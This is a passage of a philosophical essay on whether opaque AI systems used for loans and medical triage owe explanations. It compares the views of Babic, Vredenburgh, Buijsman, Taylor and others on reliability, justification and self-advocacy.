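Tom asked about his own place in the queue. A doctor could answer him by comparing his condition with those of the patients above him and concluding that 57th was fair. This would justify his place without anyone knowing how the algorithm had produced it. But the doctor would in effect have ranked Tom again, and might well have found a mistake.

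A loan officer at the bank could likewise read the applicant's file and conclude that anyone with so much debt and such a new job is a poor risk. But the bank bought the network to weigh these facts better than its officers could. Where the officer can't tell from the file whether the applicant would repay, the only justification left is that a reliable network gave the applicant a low score. That reason applies equally to all 1,000 people the network refused, including the 200 who would have repaid. It may justify the bank's policy of using the network, but it can't show that this particular refusal was right.

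Some of the normative standards that Babic and colleagues propose also depend on what caused the output. If race must never play a part, someone has to find out whether it did. They concede in a footnote that an appeals court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe, so a bad enough motive can outweigh good written reasons. In their version of the flu example, the hospital refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. They think this might be acceptable if the White patients are sicker, but perhaps not if doctors are missing illness in Black patients. The hospital can't tell which is true from the fourfold difference alone.

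Another of their examples is a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates organs fairly, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. People would trust the algorithm less once they understood it, so understanding doesn't guarantee trust. If the algorithm were opaque, they might go on trusting it, because an auditor would probably test for race and sex but nobody would think of testing for red sports cars.

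The appeals court analogy has a further weakness. The trial judge writes the opinion, but a network gives no reasons, so the bank's staff would have to write them after seeing the score, and, like the parole board, they would be tempted to choose respectable ones. Babic and colleagues accept that people can invent justifications, but reply that a company required to state its reasons at least gives others something to challenge. This is a real benefit, since an applicant who is told they were refused because of their debt can argue that the debt is too small to matter, although they still can't tell whether it affected the 0.30.

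### What the applicant needs

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need explanations for informed self-advocacy, which means acting for themselves within institutions. This includes having a say in the rules, planning around them, and holding decision-makers to account when they make a mistake or act unfairly. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of these things because nobody tells him what he is charged with or how the court works. In a real case, colleagues of Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., lost their jobs partly because of a secret and complicated model. Bax asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain.

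On Vredenburgh's account, something counts as a right if it protects an important and widespread interest, nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and the burden it imposes is tolerable. The interest in self-advocacy is strongest where institutions have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. Someone who needs a mortgage, for example, can choose between banks but can hardly avoid banks altogether.

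Vredenburgh argues that an audit doesn't protect this interest well enough, because most people can't turn evidence into a complaint. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs that involved personality tests. Every employer rejected him, and he learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal authorities. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position don't have a father who is a lawyer. They would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant before they could see what was wrong with using it.

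Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to state the rules they apply and the main reasons for those rules, so that people can object to them. She doesn't ask for motivating reasons either. Decision-makers should also explain what generally leads to the outcomes the rules reward. A lender might tell applicants that people with less debt relative to their income repay more often. People should also have access to free experts, because many couldn't use even a clear explanation without help.

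Knowing the general rule a system follows can help people challenge its decisions. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, although many claimants had seasonal work. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were entitled to benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge mistaken debts without learning anything more about their own cases.

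That worked because the government's rule was simple enough to state in a sentence, but the bank's network has no such rule. Vredenburgh suggests describing complicated systems with simpler models that approximate them, which is optimistic given how easily those models can mislead. Where such a description would be too inaccurate, Vredenburgh argues that institutions shouldn't use an opaque procedure for high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements if it leaves people unable to understand how to meet its requirements. Vredenburgh counts credit among these entitlements.

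Critics of Vredenburgh object to a general right to explanation. Cordasco and colleagues argue that explanations help people advocate for themselves only when the explanations are true and others can check them. They argue that meeting both conditions makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover what to look for as they go along. On this view, self-advocacy alone can't support a general right, though legality, fairness or trust may still require an explanation in particular cases. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, similarly describe a general right as often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

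The first objection could be serious for an investor choosing between startup founders, since nobody can list in advance what makes a good founder. It is less serious for a bank, which already knows that debt and income matter. On FICO's credit data, interpretable models were about as accurate as opaque ones.

### What the loan officer needs

Buijsman argues that even if people care only about good outcomes, decision-makers need explanations too, because outcomes depend partly on how well decision-makers use the system's output.

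An accuracy figure from an audit gives people surprisingly little help in deciding how much to rely on a system. Buijsman describes a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people who thought a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who thought it was 60% accurate still agreed with it 75% of the time. In a 2024 experiment by Spatola, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and others explanations as well. Those who got only answers relied on it more, and continued to do so after it became less accurate.

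The loan officer also has to combine the score with everything else they know. Suppose they read the file and think the applicant is as likely to default as to repay, which is odds of 1 to 1. An audit has found that scores as low as 0.30 are three times as common among people who default. If the score reflects facts that the officer hasn't considered, and those facts are independent of the ones they have, then

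odds after seeing the score = 1 × 3 = 3 to 1

and the chance of default rises to 75%. But if the score reflects only the debt and the new job, which the officer has already taken into account, it adds nothing and the chance stays at 50%. The score and the network's reliability are the same in both cases. What differs is which facts drove the score.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks people can do without an explanation if they know which factors a system uses. When a person and a system agree despite relying on different factors, their agreement is stronger evidence than if they had relied on the same ones. Buijsman replies that knowing the factors doesn't settle disagreements. If a loan officer and a neural network both use an applicant's debt but reach opposite conclusions, the officer needs to know how the debt affected the network's result. Even when they agree, the reason may be only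 that they share a bias.

The bank could record its officers' opinions before they saw the score, then measure how often the score was right when they were wrong. This would show how much weight to give the score on average, but not whether this applicant was an exception.

Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still led to better decisions despite all these problems, an argument from outcomes would favour using it, but would rather avoid the problems by giving AI a different role. In one project, software for diagnosing sepsis suggests possibilities and further tests instead of predicting who has it, so doctors can explain the diagnosis from the test results. A health insurer uses AI to approve straightforward claims and has employees decide the rest without its help, so every customer whose claim is rejected can talk to someone who knows why.

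Buijsman argues that an audit can't give applicants what they need to dispute the reasoning behind a decision. Published goals, error rates and tests for bias let people object to the system as a whole. But a person can accept that the system is good and that all the facts in their file are correct, and still think it drew the wrong conclusion about them.

### Are people any less opaque?

Requiring explanations for AI decisions may seem to be a double standard, since doctors also act on hunches they cannot explain. Babic and colleagues compare the human mind to a black box, and think people look for a machine's motives because they are used to asking about each other's. The loan officers whom the network replaced may have refused applicants because of an accent or a bad mood, yet sincerely given debt as the reason.

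Vredenburgh argues that requiring explanations from algorithms isn't a double standard, because bureaucracies can be just as opaque and people have the same right to an explanation from them. On this view, an official who refuses someone a benefit and can't state the rule wrongs them in the same way as an unexplained refusal by a neural network would.

Buijsman answers that imperfect human explanations are still useful, because other people can assess them. A loan officer who says that the applicant's debt was too high may be wrong about their own motives. But the applicant can ask how much debt would have been acceptable, and a manager can check whether the officer approved anyone who owed more. The bank can also hold the officer to that reason in later decisions. People can't question a network's bare score in this way, because it comes without a reason.

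Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Taylor cites, go further and argue that automated systems should meet a higher standard than people. One argument is that the bank can test a network in ways it can't test a person. It can rerun an application with a different address, but an officer can't forget the original address and judge the application again. Networks are also worth testing more thoroughly because one bad rule can affect every applicant, whereas a prejudiced officer affects only the people they deal with.

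The objection does succeed against requiring a bank to reconstruct every step of a network's calculation before using it, because no loan officer could provide such a reconstruction. None of the defenders of explanation discussed here asks for that.

### Two letters about the same refusal

The five positions would have the bank do rather different things about the refused loan.

| Position | What would make the refusal acceptable | What the applicant would learn |
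|---|---|---|
| Reliability (London, Durán and Jongsma) | Good evidence that the network is reliable for this task | How often the network is right |
| Outcomes (Taylor) | Refusals that don't treat groups unfairly or harm society | What the network does to applicants overall |
| Justifiability (Babic and colleagues) | Good reasons for the process, its results or both | Those reasons, whether or not they drove the score |
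| Self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | Rules that applicants can understand, challenge and plan around | The rules, the reasons for them and what helps people meet them |
| Decision-makers' needs (Buijsman) | A person who can explain the decision without the score | That person's reasons |

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that it refused the loan because of their high debt, since people with that much debt often fail to repay. The letter is accurate, because the applicant would have scored 0.55 with low debt. Another bank sends an identical letter, but the debt barely affected its network's score, which was low mainly because of the applicant's address.

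On Babic and colleagues' view, the second letter could still justify the refusal, provided using the address was not objectionable. High debt counts in favour of refusing a loan, regardless of what the network responded to. On Vredenburgh's view, the letter fails because an applicant who spent two years paying off the debt and applied again would be refused again. Buijsman would add that the applicant couldn't dispute the real reasoning, since they would be arguing about their debt.

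They disagree about whether good reasons can justify a decision that nobody made for those reasons. The idea that they can is plausible when an outsider is judging whether a refusal was acceptable, but much less so when the applicant has to act on the reasons, because the applicant needs to know what the bank will respond to next time. A wrong explanation of this can leave the applicant worse off than no explanation.

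The disagreement matters less for this loan than it seems. Babic and colleagues still favour interpretable models for critical decisions where such models work, and they defend justifiability mainly for images, genetic data, health records and similar data. London's argument is about fields where people understand the causes poorly. The bank's scorecard is nearly as accurate as the network, so the bank would struggle to use either argument to justify keeping the network for refusals.

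Reliability is enough for some other uses of the same network. The bank could add up all its current borrowers' scores to estimate how much to set aside for bad loans next year. That estimate only has to be right on average, and nobody loses a loan because of it, so the bank wouldn't owe any borrower an explanation of their score.
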